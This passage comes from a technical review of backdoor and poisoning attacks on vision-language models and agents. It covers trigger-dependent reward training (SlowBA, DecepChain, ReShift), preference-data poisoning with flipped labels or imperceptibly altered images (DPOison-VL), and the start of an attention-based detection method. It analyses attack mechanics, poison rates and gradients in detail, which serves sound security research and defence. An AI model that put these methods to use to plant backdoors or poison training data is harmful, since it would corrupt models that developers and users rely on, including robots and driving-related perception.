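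The BEAT paper also shows three EB-ALFRED images that activated the backdoor even though only part of a vase was visible or the scene contained several different vases. These are selected successes, so they show that such activations happen but not how often.

A second test changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every task. Users often rewrite this prompt, which would disable a backdoor that depended on the original wording. Zhan and colleagues had a GPT model rephrase the prompt while keeping its meaning, and gave the new version to the backdoored Qwen2-VL on VAB-OmniGibson. F1 was 0.924, practically the same as before, while the ASR fell from 77.9% to 65.9%.

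The 12-point drop is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be chance. If it is real, rewording the prompt reduced the model's ability to complete the plan more than its ability to detect the knife. The result comes from one paraphrase that kept all the important details, and a user who adapts the robot to a different job might change the prompt much more.

### Why GPT-4o received only half of the attack

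GPT-4o received only the first stage of BEAT, SFT, because OpenAI's service didn't offer DPO with images. Its results are therefore best compared with those of the other models after SFT alone. On EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o's ASR of 55.8% lies between Qwen2-VL's 40.2% and InternVL3's 69.0%. On VAB-OmniGibson, it had the lowest ASR of the three, at 32.4%. The GPT-4o results are considerably weaker than the best results for the open models, but given the missing stage, they don't show that the larger model is more resistant to BEAT.

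GPT-4o initially had an ASR of zero on both benchmarks, even with as much attack data as ordinary data, because it never learned to switch behaviour at the trigger step. It learned the backdoor only after a further round of fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues attribute the initial failure to GPT-4o's safety alignment. That is plausible, but the rare exception may also just have been hard to learn from data dominated by other steps. A test with a harmless target action, such as putting a cup on the sofa, could distinguish the two explanations.

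The backdoor that GPT-4o learned would be easy to notice because the model's benign success on EB-ALFRED fell from 36% to 14%. This is by far the largest loss in the table and well outside sampling error. The paper's statement that SFT alone lowers benign success by "up to 60%" refers to this relative drop.

### Image-based preference tuning in commercial services

In October 2024, OpenAI began letting developers fine-tune models with images (*Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API*, 2024), starting with the version of GPT-4o that Zhan and colleagues later used. Two years later, OpenAI's guide to DPO still limits the method to text inputs and outputs. OpenAI is unlikely to lift this restriction because it is closing the whole fine-tuning service. According to its timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access in May 2026, remaining customers cannot start new training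 jobs from 6 January 2027, and that version of GPT-4o shuts down eight days later.

Google is similarly restrictive. It offers preference tuning for its Gemini models, but Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* lists text as the only supported data type.

AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced DPO for Amazon's proprietary Nova models in July 2025, three months before BEAT appeared. The AWS launch table already listed images as well as text for DPO, and AWS's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* confirms this for Nova Lite and Nova Pro. The limit that Zhan and colleagues met at OpenAI therefore didn't apply to all closed models. They didn't test Nova, so whether CTL works on a closed model remains unknown.

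Preference tuning with images is now a common commercial service for open models. Together AI's *Vision fine-tuning* describes a data format with an image, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and lists supported VLMs from Qwen, Google and Meta. Fireworks AI's *Vision inputs* covers SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with images, and Alibaba Cloud has a DPO service for VLMs. These services matter less for the threat that BEAT describes, because anyone with enough computing power can already fine-tune an open model privately. But they mean that many more developers now train VLMs on preference pairs, including pairs that other people collected.

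A provider can also inspect the finished model. OpenAI evaluates each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including threats, self-harm and advice on committing crimes, and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. These categories cover harmful text and don't include a robot's physical actions, such as where it puts a knife.

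## Backdoors trained with rewards instead of preference pairs

Reinforcement learning can train a model to change its behavior when a trigger is present, as BEAT's contrastive pairs do, but without example answers. The model writes its own replies, and a program scores them using a rule that depends on whether the trigger is present.

*SlowBA* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards to train a backdoor into a VLM agent that operates websites and apps from screenshots. When a certain kind of pop-up is on the screen, the agent reasons at great length before it acts. It usually still chooses the same action, so the harm is the delay. In a test on a train-booking website, buying a ticket took 15.47 seconds with the pop-up and 8.98 seconds without it.

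### A reward that depends on the trigger

Let $s(y)$ be 1 if reply $y$ shows the attacker's behaviour and −1 if it shows the normal behaviour. The simplest trigger-dependent reward is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} s(y) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger,} \\ -s(y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose half of the training inputs contain the trigger. A model that ignores the trigger and shows the attacker's behaviour with probability $p$ on every input receives an average reward of $2p-1$ on triggered inputs and $1-2p$ on the rest, so its overall average is 0 for any $p$. A model that always shows the behaviour on triggered inputs and never on the others averages 1. As with BEAT's reversed preferences, the model gains nothing unless it responds to the trigger.

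SlowBA and most of the other reward-based attacks here use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each input, the model writes a group of replies with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and each reply gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty limits how far the model drifts from a frozen reference model. If four replies receive rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, their advantages are about −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. If all four rewards are equal, the group has no effect.

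GRPO and DPO both compare replies to the same input, and with either one the attacker creates the backdoor by reversing the ranking when the trigger appears. GRPO needs only a scoring rule instead of a pair of answers, which suits a goal such as length, where no single answer is right. But with GRPO, the model can learn only from replies it produces itself.

The attacker also needs control over the reward, which someone who only contributes data usually lacks. However, *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes an attack on text models that poisons only the prompts.

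### SlowBA's two stages

The attack starts with SFT on a small set of screens that all contain the pop-up. The training answers combine very long reasoning with the correct action, so the agent learns to produce long outputs that still end in a usable command.

The agent is then trained with GRPO on screens with and without the pop-up. When the pop-up is present, longer replies earn a higher reward. When it is absent, replies below a certain length earn zero and longer ones earn a negative reward. Neither reward depends on whether the action is correct, because Li and colleagues thought the agent had already learned this.

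The attack rewards longer replies because delay is hard to optimise directly. In replies sampled from the unattacked agent, the correlation between length and delay was 0.81, so length accounted for about 65% of the variation in delay.

Both stages would look normal in an agent's training history. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes some agents trained on preference pairs made from successful and failed attempts, and others trained with rewards that a program can check. GUI-R1, the agent that Li and colleagues attacked, was trained with such rewards on only about 3,000 examples.

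The table gives the average length of GUI-R1's replies on web pages, in tokens, after each kind of training.

| Training | With the pop-up | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 829.62 | 778.66 | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 138.98 | 129.03 | 7.7% |
| Both | 722.45 | 157.56 | 358.5% |

The agent rambles on every page after SFT alone and hardly at all after reinforcement learning alone. Only the combination makes the rambling depend on the trigger. According to Li and colleagues, the agent learns how to write extremely long replies from SFT and when to write them from reinforcement learning. BEAT splits training in the same way, using SFT to teach the attacker's plan and CTL to teach when to start it.

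Triggered replies averaged 830 tokens after SFT, and reward training shortened them to 722. Almost all of the separation between triggered and clean replies came from clean pages, where the average reply shrank by four fifths to 158 tokens. The penalty applies only to replies far longer than that, so training probably suppressed the rambling style as a whole on those pages.

### What the ablation leaves open

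SlowBA's SFT stage contained no clean pages, so nothing in it discouraged the agent from giving long answers on every page. The ablation therefore doesn't show that supervised training can't teach the agent to treat pages with and without the pop-up differently. Testing that would require a control trained by SFT on long answers for pages with the pop-up and short answers for pages without it. BEAT lacks a similar control.

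For its closest comparison with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), *SlowBA* retrains VisualTrap, an older supervised attack, on the *SlowBA* questions and answers. The retrained attack produced no difference in response length, but it also cut accuracy on clean web pages to 28.6%. The retraining seems to have damaged the agent, so this is probably not a fair test of SFT.

The figure of 358.5% is less exact than it looks. Li and colleagues tried several values for a weight that multiplies the reward on triggered screens. All the replies in a GRPO group answer the same screen, so the weight scales their rewards, the mean and the standard deviation equally and cancels out of the advantages. Changing the weight should have made no difference, yet the increase in length ranged from 276% to 359%. Unless the code departs from the published formula, this spread reflects ordinary variation between training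 runs, and it is far too small to cast doubt on the effect.

Token counts are a better measure than the timings, which are even noisier. After reinforcement learning alone, replies averaging 129 tokens took 115 seconds, while slightly longer ones took 46 seconds.

The clean pages in these comparisons had no pop-up, so the results don't show whether the agent responds only to this kind of pop-up or to any pop-up. An agent that produced overly long responses whenever it saw a cookie notice would be slow much more often than the attacker intended.

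Nearly all the experiments used the three-billion-parameter version of GUI-R1. Length increased by 256.5% on desktop screens and 178.1% on Android screens. In one test on web pages with the seven-billion-parameter version, length increased by 242%, but accuracy was not reported. Nobody has shown that the attack works on a large model.

### Accuracy when the pop-up appears

Li and colleagues report that SlowBA largely preserves accuracy. For screens with the pop-up, they cite the desktop and Android results as evidence, but the web results are worse. All figures in the table are percentages.

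| Screens | Unattacked, no pop-up | Unattacked, pop-up | Backdoored, no pop-up | Backdoored, pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 67.5 | 60.5 | 63.1 | 49.3 |
| Desktop | 34.4 | 35.6 | 33.2 | 34.9 |
| Android | 43.6 | 41.1 | 38.4 | 36.2 |

On web pages, the pop-up lowers the backdoored agent's accuracy from 63.1% to 49.3%, a drop of more than a fifth. If both figures cover the same pages, the pop-up changes the agent's action in at least 13.8% of cases.

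The pop-up accounts for part of the drop, since it also lowers the unattacked agent's accuracy by 7.0 points. But the backdoored agent loses 13.8 points and ends up 11.2 points below the unattacked agent on the same pages. On Android, the backdoor lowers accuracy by about five points with or without the pop-up, and on desktop there is no clear loss. The claim that the backdoor preserves accuracy is therefore fair for desktop screens and roughly fair for Android, but not for the web, where the replies also grew the most.

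The reward may be part of the reason. During reinforcement learning, a long reply earned the same reward whether its action was right or wrong, and only the penalty for drifting from the SFT model preserved the agent's accuracy.

### Why the reward usually comes second

A reward can strengthen only behaviour that the model already shows from time to time. Take a model that shows the attacker's behaviour on triggered inputs with probability $p$, and let $z$ be the log-odds of $p$. If that behaviour earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is $p$, and its slope is

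$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ the slope is 0.25, and at $p = 0.001$ it is about 250 times smaller. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces this gap, but a group in which no reply shows the behaviour still provides no signal for learning it. With eight replies per group, fewer than 1% of groups contain an example when $p = 0.001$, compared with about 94% if SFT has raised $p$ to 0.3.

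The same factor appears in work on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied VLM students that write their own replies while a backdoored teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. The teacher refuses to answer when an image contains the trigger. In their derivation, the training needed to start the backdoor grows roughly in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the student's initial probability of refusing.

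Experiments by Fu and colleagues show the predicted slow start and sudden rise. A Qwen2.5-VL-7B student never refused when 5% of the training images contained the trigger, but refused 99.7% of the time at 10%. The backdoor grew more gradually when students learned from replies the teacher had written. These experiments did not use reward training, so they support the mechanism but do not directly explain SlowBA.

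SlowBA only partly fits the account, because its reward is graded. A 150-token reply gets a higher reward than a 130-token one, so the agent could in principle have learned to lengthen its replies gradually without SFT. Li and colleagues found that this was unstable in practice and produced disorganised replies that made the agent's actions worse.

BEAT avoids the problem because its preference pairs contain the attacker's action, even if the model would never have chosen it. This may be why CTL without SFT still taught the model a precise switch in behavior, while SlowBA's reinforcement learning alone taught almost no switch.

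Reinforcement learning alone can teach a backdoor if the model already produces the rewarded behaviour often before training. *DecepChain* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained text models to reason plausibly towards a wrong answer when a phrase appears in a maths problem. The reward is 1 for a correct answer when the phrase is absent and 1 for a wrong answer when it is present. Even good maths models make mistakes, so there are wrong answers to reward from the start.

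With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school maths problems, SFT alone caused no loss of accuracy when the trigger phrase was present. SFT followed by GRPO turned 99.0% of correct answers into wrong ones. GRPO alone reached 98.8%, but the replies collapsed into random code or repeated sentences, and an automatic judge found none of the reasoning plausible. The same happened after SFT when GRPO lacked a rule that checked the form of the replies, so Shen and colleagues needed both SFT and that rule.

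Training can also unintentionally make a rare behaviour more common. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) studies this in text models that start with a backdoor rate of at most 0.2% and then train only on clean data.

### How general the two-stage pattern is

*ReShift* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a second reward-trained backdoor in VLMs, targets models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. When the trigger is present, the model reasons correctly at first, then appears to reconsider and settles on the attacker's answer. Training again starts with SFT alone, but reinforcement learning is then added to SFT instead of following it as a separate stage. This happens only once the model reliably gives the attacker's answer.

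For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, the ASR was between 97% and 100% on the two benchmarks used for training, and the models gave the attacker's answer to at most 4% of clean questions. On two benchmarks not used for training, Qwen's ASR fell to 74% and 79%, and it gave the attacker's answer to 12% and 14% of clean questions. When Dou and colleagues removed the reward for the attacker's answer but kept the rewards for the style of reasoning, the ASR on one training benchmark dropped from 97% to 48%. The attack therefore needs a reward for the attacker's answer, even after SFT has taught the model to give it.

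Plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning doesn't always implant a backdoor. In *MirageBackdoor*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this as a baseline on five text models and four sets of reasoning problems. The ASR was 0% in four of the 20 combinations, and with Qwen2.5-7B it ranged from 0% on one set to 100% on another. Their proposed attack adds further training signals to both stages, and its ASR never fell below 63.8%. One possible reason for the zeros is that SFT on a small share of poisoned data sometimes left the behaviour too rare for reinforcement learning to reward, but the paper doesn't test this.

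*AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu et al., 2026) backdoored agents that operate phones, so that the app icon in a notification determines the agent's next command. It first trained the agent to tell the icons apart and then used SFT to attach a command to each one. Neither step used rewards or preference pairs. The average ASR over three triggers was between 90% and 96% on four agents, compared with 37% to 82% for simpler supervised poisoning, although the poisoned data also differed.

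The reversal makes sense because the agent can already perform the commands, which are single steps such as returning to the home screen. The hard part is recognising a small icon. In BEAT and SlowBA, by contrast, the agent first has to learn a long plan or an unusual way of writing.

Attacks on robot policies still rely mainly on demonstrations. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), like BEAT, uses scenes that match their clean counterparts except for the trigger, but it trains on them with an ordinary supervised loss. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) examines four robot models trained on demonstrations and poisons those demonstrations. Attackers can therefore make a backdoor precise by adding a separate stage in which the model learns when to act, and they have done this to VLMs with preference pairs, rewards and plain supervised training.

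## Poisoning the preference data that someone else trains on

BEAT and SlowBA both require the attacker to run the training. An attacker who only contributes preference pairs controls what those pairs contain, but the victim runs the training, using ordinary DPO. In attacks on text models, researchers have reversed the preference labels, rewritten the answers or added a trigger word to the prompts. With a VLM, an attacker can leave all the text correct and change only the images.

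### Trigger words and false labels in text models

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack in which a dishonest annotator writes harmful requests that end in a secret word, then marks the more harmful of two replies as better. The developer trains a reward model on these labels, then uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, to train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

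Poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs was enough to corrupt the reward model. When trained on clean data, the model preferred the safer reply in about 73% of test pairs, whether or not the secret word was present. With the poisoned data, its accuracy fell to 42.5% when the word was present but was 74.5% when it wasn't. Getting the backdoor into the finished language model required poisoning about 5% of the pairs. At 3%, the attack worked only if PPO ran for longer or the attacker kept to a single harmful topic.

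*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack that uses no trigger. To make a model praise or criticise a target, such as Coca Cola or refugees, the attacker adds preference pairs in which the preferred reply does so. The added pairs amounted to 1% to 5% of the original data. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. In ten of the twelve combinations with a positive sentiment, the model praised the target in at least 95% of its replies, even to unrelated questions, so a user would notice within minutes.

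Both of these studies trained through a reward model. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) attacked DPO instead, using a trigger and reversed labels like those of Rando and Tramèr. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough, a result they first published in 2024, whereas backdoors through PPO needed at least 4%. However, they selected the poisoned pairs for their influence on training. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO needed 4% to 5%.

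The table shows how much more harmful the replies became when the trigger was present, as measured by a reward model trained on clean data. The figures are for the longest training runs.

| Model | 0.5% poison, random | 0.5%, selected | 1%, selected | 4%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

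By this measure, poisoning 0.5% of the data with selected pairs clearly affected every model, but so did poisoning less than 4% at random. GPT-4's harmfulness ratings for Llama 2 support the headline claim better, at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison. Selecting the pairs is also demanding, because the attacker first has to train a model on the clean data. Llama 2's most influential pairs had almost no overlap with those of the other two models, so an attacker who guessed the wrong model might gain little from the selection.

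Without a trigger, even when the attacker chose which examples to poison, they had to make up about 25% of the data before the model became generally harmful. Baumgärtner and colleagues needed far less poisoned data, but they wanted a much narrower change.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) later ran triggered attacks on 22 text models trained with DPO. In one set of tests, they used 3% of the data to teach each model to mention a target, such as Tesla or Donald Trump, when the prompt ended in a certain short question. Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised the share of replies that mentioned the target by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b, compared with a clean model. Without the trigger, most poisoned models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

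Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the average increase was 31 points at 7 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. For Llama-2, it was 67 points at 7 billion and 12 at 13 billion. *PoisonBench* also found a log-linear relationship between the poison rate and the effect, and some models responded to triggers that had never appeared in the poisoned data.

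### The pull of a single false label

The DPO gradient helps explain why the poison rate matters. For a pair with margin $\Delta$, the gradient is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,b$, where $b$ is the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected answer's. If an attacker flips the label, the gradient becomes $+\beta\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,b$. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the flip shifts the gradient by exactly $\beta b$.

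Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study this shift in log-linear models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. There $b$ is just the difference between the two answers' features, so each flip shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training. To make the victim arrive at particular weights, the attacker's shifts have to cancel the pull $g$ that the clean data would exert at those weights. With features of length at most one, this requires at least

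$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. If $g$ has length 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, fewer than 100 flips can't succeed. A larger clean dataset usually pulls harder, so the attacker needs more flips. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result in the same direction, according to which the number of injected pairs has to grow in proportion to the original dataset.

In the DPO experiments of Pathmanathan and colleagues, a smaller $\beta$ made models more vulnerable. The formula seems to imply the opposite, because each flip counts for less when $\beta$ is small. The two results are compatible because $g$ also depends on $\beta$, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its reference.

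A lower bound on the number of flipped labels doesn't establish how few a well-designed attack needs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows that different sets of flips can lead to the same reward model. When a dataset has many more pairs than the reward model has features, much of the data is redundant, and an attacker can often reach the same result with fewer flips. A developer who uses crude attacks to estimate the risk may therefore underestimate it.

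### Poison made of correct pairs

Preference data can steer a model even when every label is genuine, which leaves no false labels for a careful annotator to find by reading the pairs. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, selected subsets of an existing preference dataset that made text models sycophantic or misaligned. They did not alter the pairs, and the effect carried over to models other than the one used for the selection. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the same selection method to four public preference datasets and keeps every original label. In these experiments the selected pairs make up the training set, so they show what someone who curates a whole dataset could do, but they don't test an attacker who contributes only a few percent of the data.

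*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) describes an attacker who contributes to preference data that someone else trains on. Jian and Yang call the attack clean preference poisoning because it alters only the images and leaves every label correct. For example, a contributed pair might show a blue car and ask what colour it is. The preferred answer describes a blue car and the rejected one a red car, so any annotator would approve the pair. But the attacker has altered the photograph, changing each colour value by at most about 3% of its range. After training on enough of these pairs, the victim's model calls red cars blue in unaltered photographs.

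The attacker's problem has two levels:

$$\min_{\delta}\; T\big(\theta^*(\delta)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\delta) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z\,\in\, D\,\cup\, P_\delta} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(z;\theta).$$

In the second expression, the victim trains with DPO on the clean pairs $D$ and the poisoned pairs $P_\delta$ together to get the weights $\theta^*$. The attacker can influence these weights only through the image changes $\delta$. The first expression is the attacker's goal. $T$ is the log-probability per token of the correct answer minus that of the attacker's answer, averaged over unaltered target images, here red cars. When $T$ is below zero, the attacker's answer has the higher log-probability per token on average.

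Retraining a VLM to test every small change to an image would be far too expensive, so Jian and Yang approximate the victim's training by one step from the starting weights $\theta_0$. If $g_c$ and $g_p$ are the DPO gradients of the clean and poisoned pairs and $\eta$ is the step size, then

$$T(\theta_0 - \eta\,(g_c + g_p)) \approx T(\theta_0) - \eta\,\nabla T \cdot g_c - \eta\,\nabla T \cdot g_p.$$

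Only the last term depends on the altered images. It lowers $T$ most under gradient alignment, when $g_p$ points in the same direction as $\nabla T$. The poisoned pairs then move the weights in the direction that training directly on the wrong answer would.

Flipping a pair's label reverses the direction in which that pair moves the model's weights. An attacker can also change the direction by altering the image and leaving the label as it is. The vector $b$ depends on the image as well as the two answers, because training teaches the model to associate the preferred answer with whatever it detects in that image.

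### A correct pair with a wrong effect

A toy model, not taken from the paper, illustrates this. It detects two features in a photograph of a car. Hue is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and a faint texture is 0.5 in every ordinary photograph. The model multiplies each feature by its own weight, adds the results and answers "blue" if the sum is positive. The weights start at 2 for hue and 0 for texture, and each training step on a pair that prefers "blue" adds the photograph's feature values to them. In the altered photographs, the hue is still 1 but the texture is 4.

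| Training | Weights | Sum for a blue car | Sum for a red car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Three steps on ordinary blue cars | 5 and 1.5 | 5.75 | −4.25 |
| Three steps on altered blue cars | 5 and 12 | 11 | 1 |

Training on ordinary blue cars also makes the model more certain about red ones. The model learns from the altered photographs to associate the texture with "blue", and since red cars have some of that texture too, it now classifies them as blue. Every training label was correct, and the model still recognises blue cars.

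In the toy model, the attack works because the altered photographs share a feature with the target images. But in a real VLM, giving images similar features in the vision encoder doesn't work well. Jian and Yang tried this older approach, called feature collision, and got an ASR between 1.8% and 12.5%. Gradient alignment accounts for how the whole model responds, including the answers it has to generate.

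Jian and Yang also derive a condition for the preference to reverse over many steps. Let $\psi_c$ and $\psi_p$ be the average pushes of a clean and a poisoned pair towards the wrong answer, and $\kappa$ a threshold that depends on the model and the training. If the poisoned pairs push harder than $\kappa$ and the clean ones less, the required ratio of poisoned to clean pairs is

$$\rho > \frac{\kappa - \psi_c}{\psi_p - \kappa}.$$

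With invented values of $\kappa = 1$, $\psi_c = 0$ and $\psi_p = 51$, a poison rate just above 2% is enough. The guarantee assumes plain gradient descent and a smooth loss, but the victim models in the experiments were trained with a different optimiser. It therefore explains why a few strong pairs can outweigh many neutral ones, but it can't predict an attack success rate. In a test with the car task, the one-step approximation closely matched the change in $T$ after a real step.

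### Attack results

Jian and Yang tested four open VLMs: Qwen3-VL with two and eight billion parameters, and InternVL3.5 with one and eight billion. The clean training set had 12,283 preference pairs. The attacker wants the model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden in the identity task, and to call red cars blue and red traffic lights green in the two colour tasks. Jian and Yang tested each task on 400 images that the attacker had not used, 200 of the target class and 200 of the class in the contributed photographs.

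The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-2B as percentages, averaged over three runs. The first figure in each cell is the ASR, the share of target images for which the model gives the attacker's answer. The second is clean accuracy, which Jian and Yang measure on the other class (Biden, blue cars and green lights).

| Contributed data | Trump as Biden, 2% poison | Red car as blue, 5% poison | Red light as green, 2% poison |
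|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 / 88.5 | 0.5 / 90.0 | 1.0 / 90.2 |
| Correct pairs with random noise | 2.5 / 86.2 | 0.0 / 97.5 | 1.0 / 92.0 |
| Flipped labels | 83.8 / 84.8 | 64.0 / 91.8 | 98.5 / 97.2 |
| DPOison-VL | 79.8 / 86.0 | 66.5 / 97.8 | 98.0 / 97.2 |

Random noise of the same maximum strength had almost no effect, so the effect must come from the specific pattern of changes. An automatic judge scored the replies, and the researchers' own ratings were close, at 79.5%, 67.0% and 95.5%.

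Correct labels did about as well as false ones, even though the flipped pairs directly showed the victim the target images with the wrong answer marked as preferred. The paper reports that DPOison-VL surpasses flipping on cars, but its 2.5-point lead on 200 test images is only about half a standard error. Its four-point deficit on the identity task is about one standard error. The flipping baseline only swaps the two answers, and a better choice of flips might work better.

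Poisoning hardly changed general ability. In the traffic-light task, Qwen3-VL-2B's score on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photographs, was 37.9% without poison and 37.6% with 5% poison. Its score on GQA, another visual question set, went from 57.6% to 57.3%. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to attack, much as in *PoisonBench*. Qwen3-VL-2B was easier to attack than the 8B model on traffic lights but harder on cars.

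The method also worked for a less clear-cut error, describing junk food as healthy. At a poison rate of 2%, the attack success rate was 97.0% for Qwen3-VL-2B, 87.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 48.5% for InternVL3.5-8B.

Jian and Yang describe the image changes as imperceptible. They measured the size of the changes and had an AI model check whether the images kept their meaning, but an image can keep its meaning and still look slightly wrong to a person.

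Clean accuracy is a weaker safeguard here than it appears, because the correct answer for the clean images is also the answer the attacker wants for the target images. A model that called every car blue would score 100% on both measures. The toy model has this fault, since after poisoning it would also answer "blue" for a car with a hue of zero. The general benchmarks would show a broad collapse but could easily miss a bias confined to cars. Tests with white cars, yellow lights and photographs of other politicians would show how narrow the error is.

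### Backdoor or targeted poisoning

In the formal definition of a backdoor, the attacker inserts a trigger into an input that the model would otherwise handle correctly. In DPOison-VL, the user shows the model an ordinary photograph, and the model gets it wrong without the attacker having inserted a trigger into it.

Most of the literature would therefore not call this attack a backdoor. *PoisonBench* uses the word only for behaviour that depends on a predefined pattern in the user's query. Pathmanathan and colleagues classify their own attacks without a trigger as "non-backdoor", and *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists trigger-based backdoors, label flipping and semantic poisoning as separate categories. Jian and Yang call their attack poisoning and cite its clean inputs at test time as a difference from earlier backdoors.

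The attack can be called a backdoor by analogy with BEAT, where the trigger is a kitchen knife, an ordinary object that the robot's camera sees without any digital tampering. A red traffic light could likewise count as a trigger. In both cases an attacker trains the model to respond to something visible and leaves much of its other behaviour intact. Usage of the term also varies, since Baumgärtner and colleagues write of installing a backdoor in a reward model although their attack has no trigger.

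The cases differ in whether the cue can disappear without changing the right answer. The robot should still tidy the kitchen if someone takes the knife off the counter. But if the red light turns green, the right answer changes too, because the user asked about the light's color. A contrastive pair in BEAT's sense differs only in the trigger and leaves the user's task unchanged, so no such pair is possible for this attack.

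Ordinary testing is more likely to expose the traffic-light attack than BEAT's backdoor. A developer who showed the poisoned Qwen3-VL-2B twenty photographs of red traffic lights would probably see it fail on nearly all of them, but one who didn't know BEAT's trigger would have to guess which of thousands of objects to put in the room. "Targeted poisoning" is therefore a better name than "backdoor" for the traffic-light attack, although the distinction is less clear when the target class is so rare that ordinary tests seldom include it. The different name doesn't imply that the attack is less severe, since a model that mistakes red lights for green is dangerous with or without a hidden trigger.

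Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a trigger made it far easier to induce general harmfulness, but *Best-of-Venom* and DPOison-VL achieved narrower changes without a trigger, at poison rates of 5% or less. A low poison rate in one of these studies is therefore poor evidence that a low rate would be enough for the attacks in the others.

### The victim's starting weights

The attacker in DPOison-VL computes gradients on the exact model the victim starts from. This is realistic if the victim takes an open model from a public hub and applies preference training directly. But many developers first run SFT on their own data, which changes the weights, so the attacker no longer has the right ones.

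The transfer experiments best indicate how much this matters. Jian and Yang altered the images for Qwen3-VL-2B, then trained the other three models on them. As a control, they trained each model on the same pairs with unaltered images, and the ASR never exceeded 0.5%. The table shows the ASR with the altered images, in percent.

| Victim | Trump as Biden | Red car as blue | Red light as green |
|---|---|---|---|
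| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0 | 15.0 | 42.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.5 | 18.5 | 41.0 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.5 | 15.5 | 59.0 |

The control makes this good evidence that the image changes themselves transfer, even to a different family of models. But the attack is much weaker than on the intended model, where the three rates were 79.8%, 66.5% and 98.0%. The rates might fall somewhere in between if the victim has only fine-tuned the intended model, but Jian and Yang didn't test that case. The identity results for InternVL3.5 are harder to interpret because these models often refuse to name people.

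The victim's other data may matter as much as its weights. The clean set consisted of image descriptions and yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. It had no direct questions about the colour of cars or traffic lights, so little in it contradicted the poisoned pairs. Including many correctly labelled red cars might make the attack less effective, but it would also make the contributed pairs less conspicuous. In the existing dataset, a poison rate of 5% means about 600 pairs with questions about the colour of a car, while the clean pairs include no such questions.

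## Finding poisoned examples in training data

A developer who trains a VLM on other people's examples can search them for poison before releasing the model, and a fine-tuning service can search the data its customers upload. Someone who downloads a checkpoint cannot, because the download contains weights but no training examples. The methods in this section are meant to stop attackers who contribute data to someone else's training. They do not protect against BEAT's main attacker, who trains a model privately and then publishes it.

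### Attention shares in TCAP

In *TCAP*, Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) fine-tune a VLM on all the suspect data, including the poisoned examples, and then examine how the resulting model processes each training example.

They measure attention. A VLM contains hundreds of attention heads, components that each assign a weight to every earlier token when the model produces the next one. TCAP records these weights for the first token of the answer and adds them up over three parts of the input: the system instructions (including the fixed markers of the chat format), the image and the user's text. For each head, the three shares add up to one:

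$$\alpha_{\text{sys}} + \alpha_{\text{vis}} + \alpha_{\text{txt}} = 1.$$

A trigger disrupts this division in a few heads in the deeper layers. Some shift attention from the system instructions to the part of the input that contains the trigger, while others do the reverse. A head that usually gives the system instructions 40% of its attention might give them 5% on a poisoned example.

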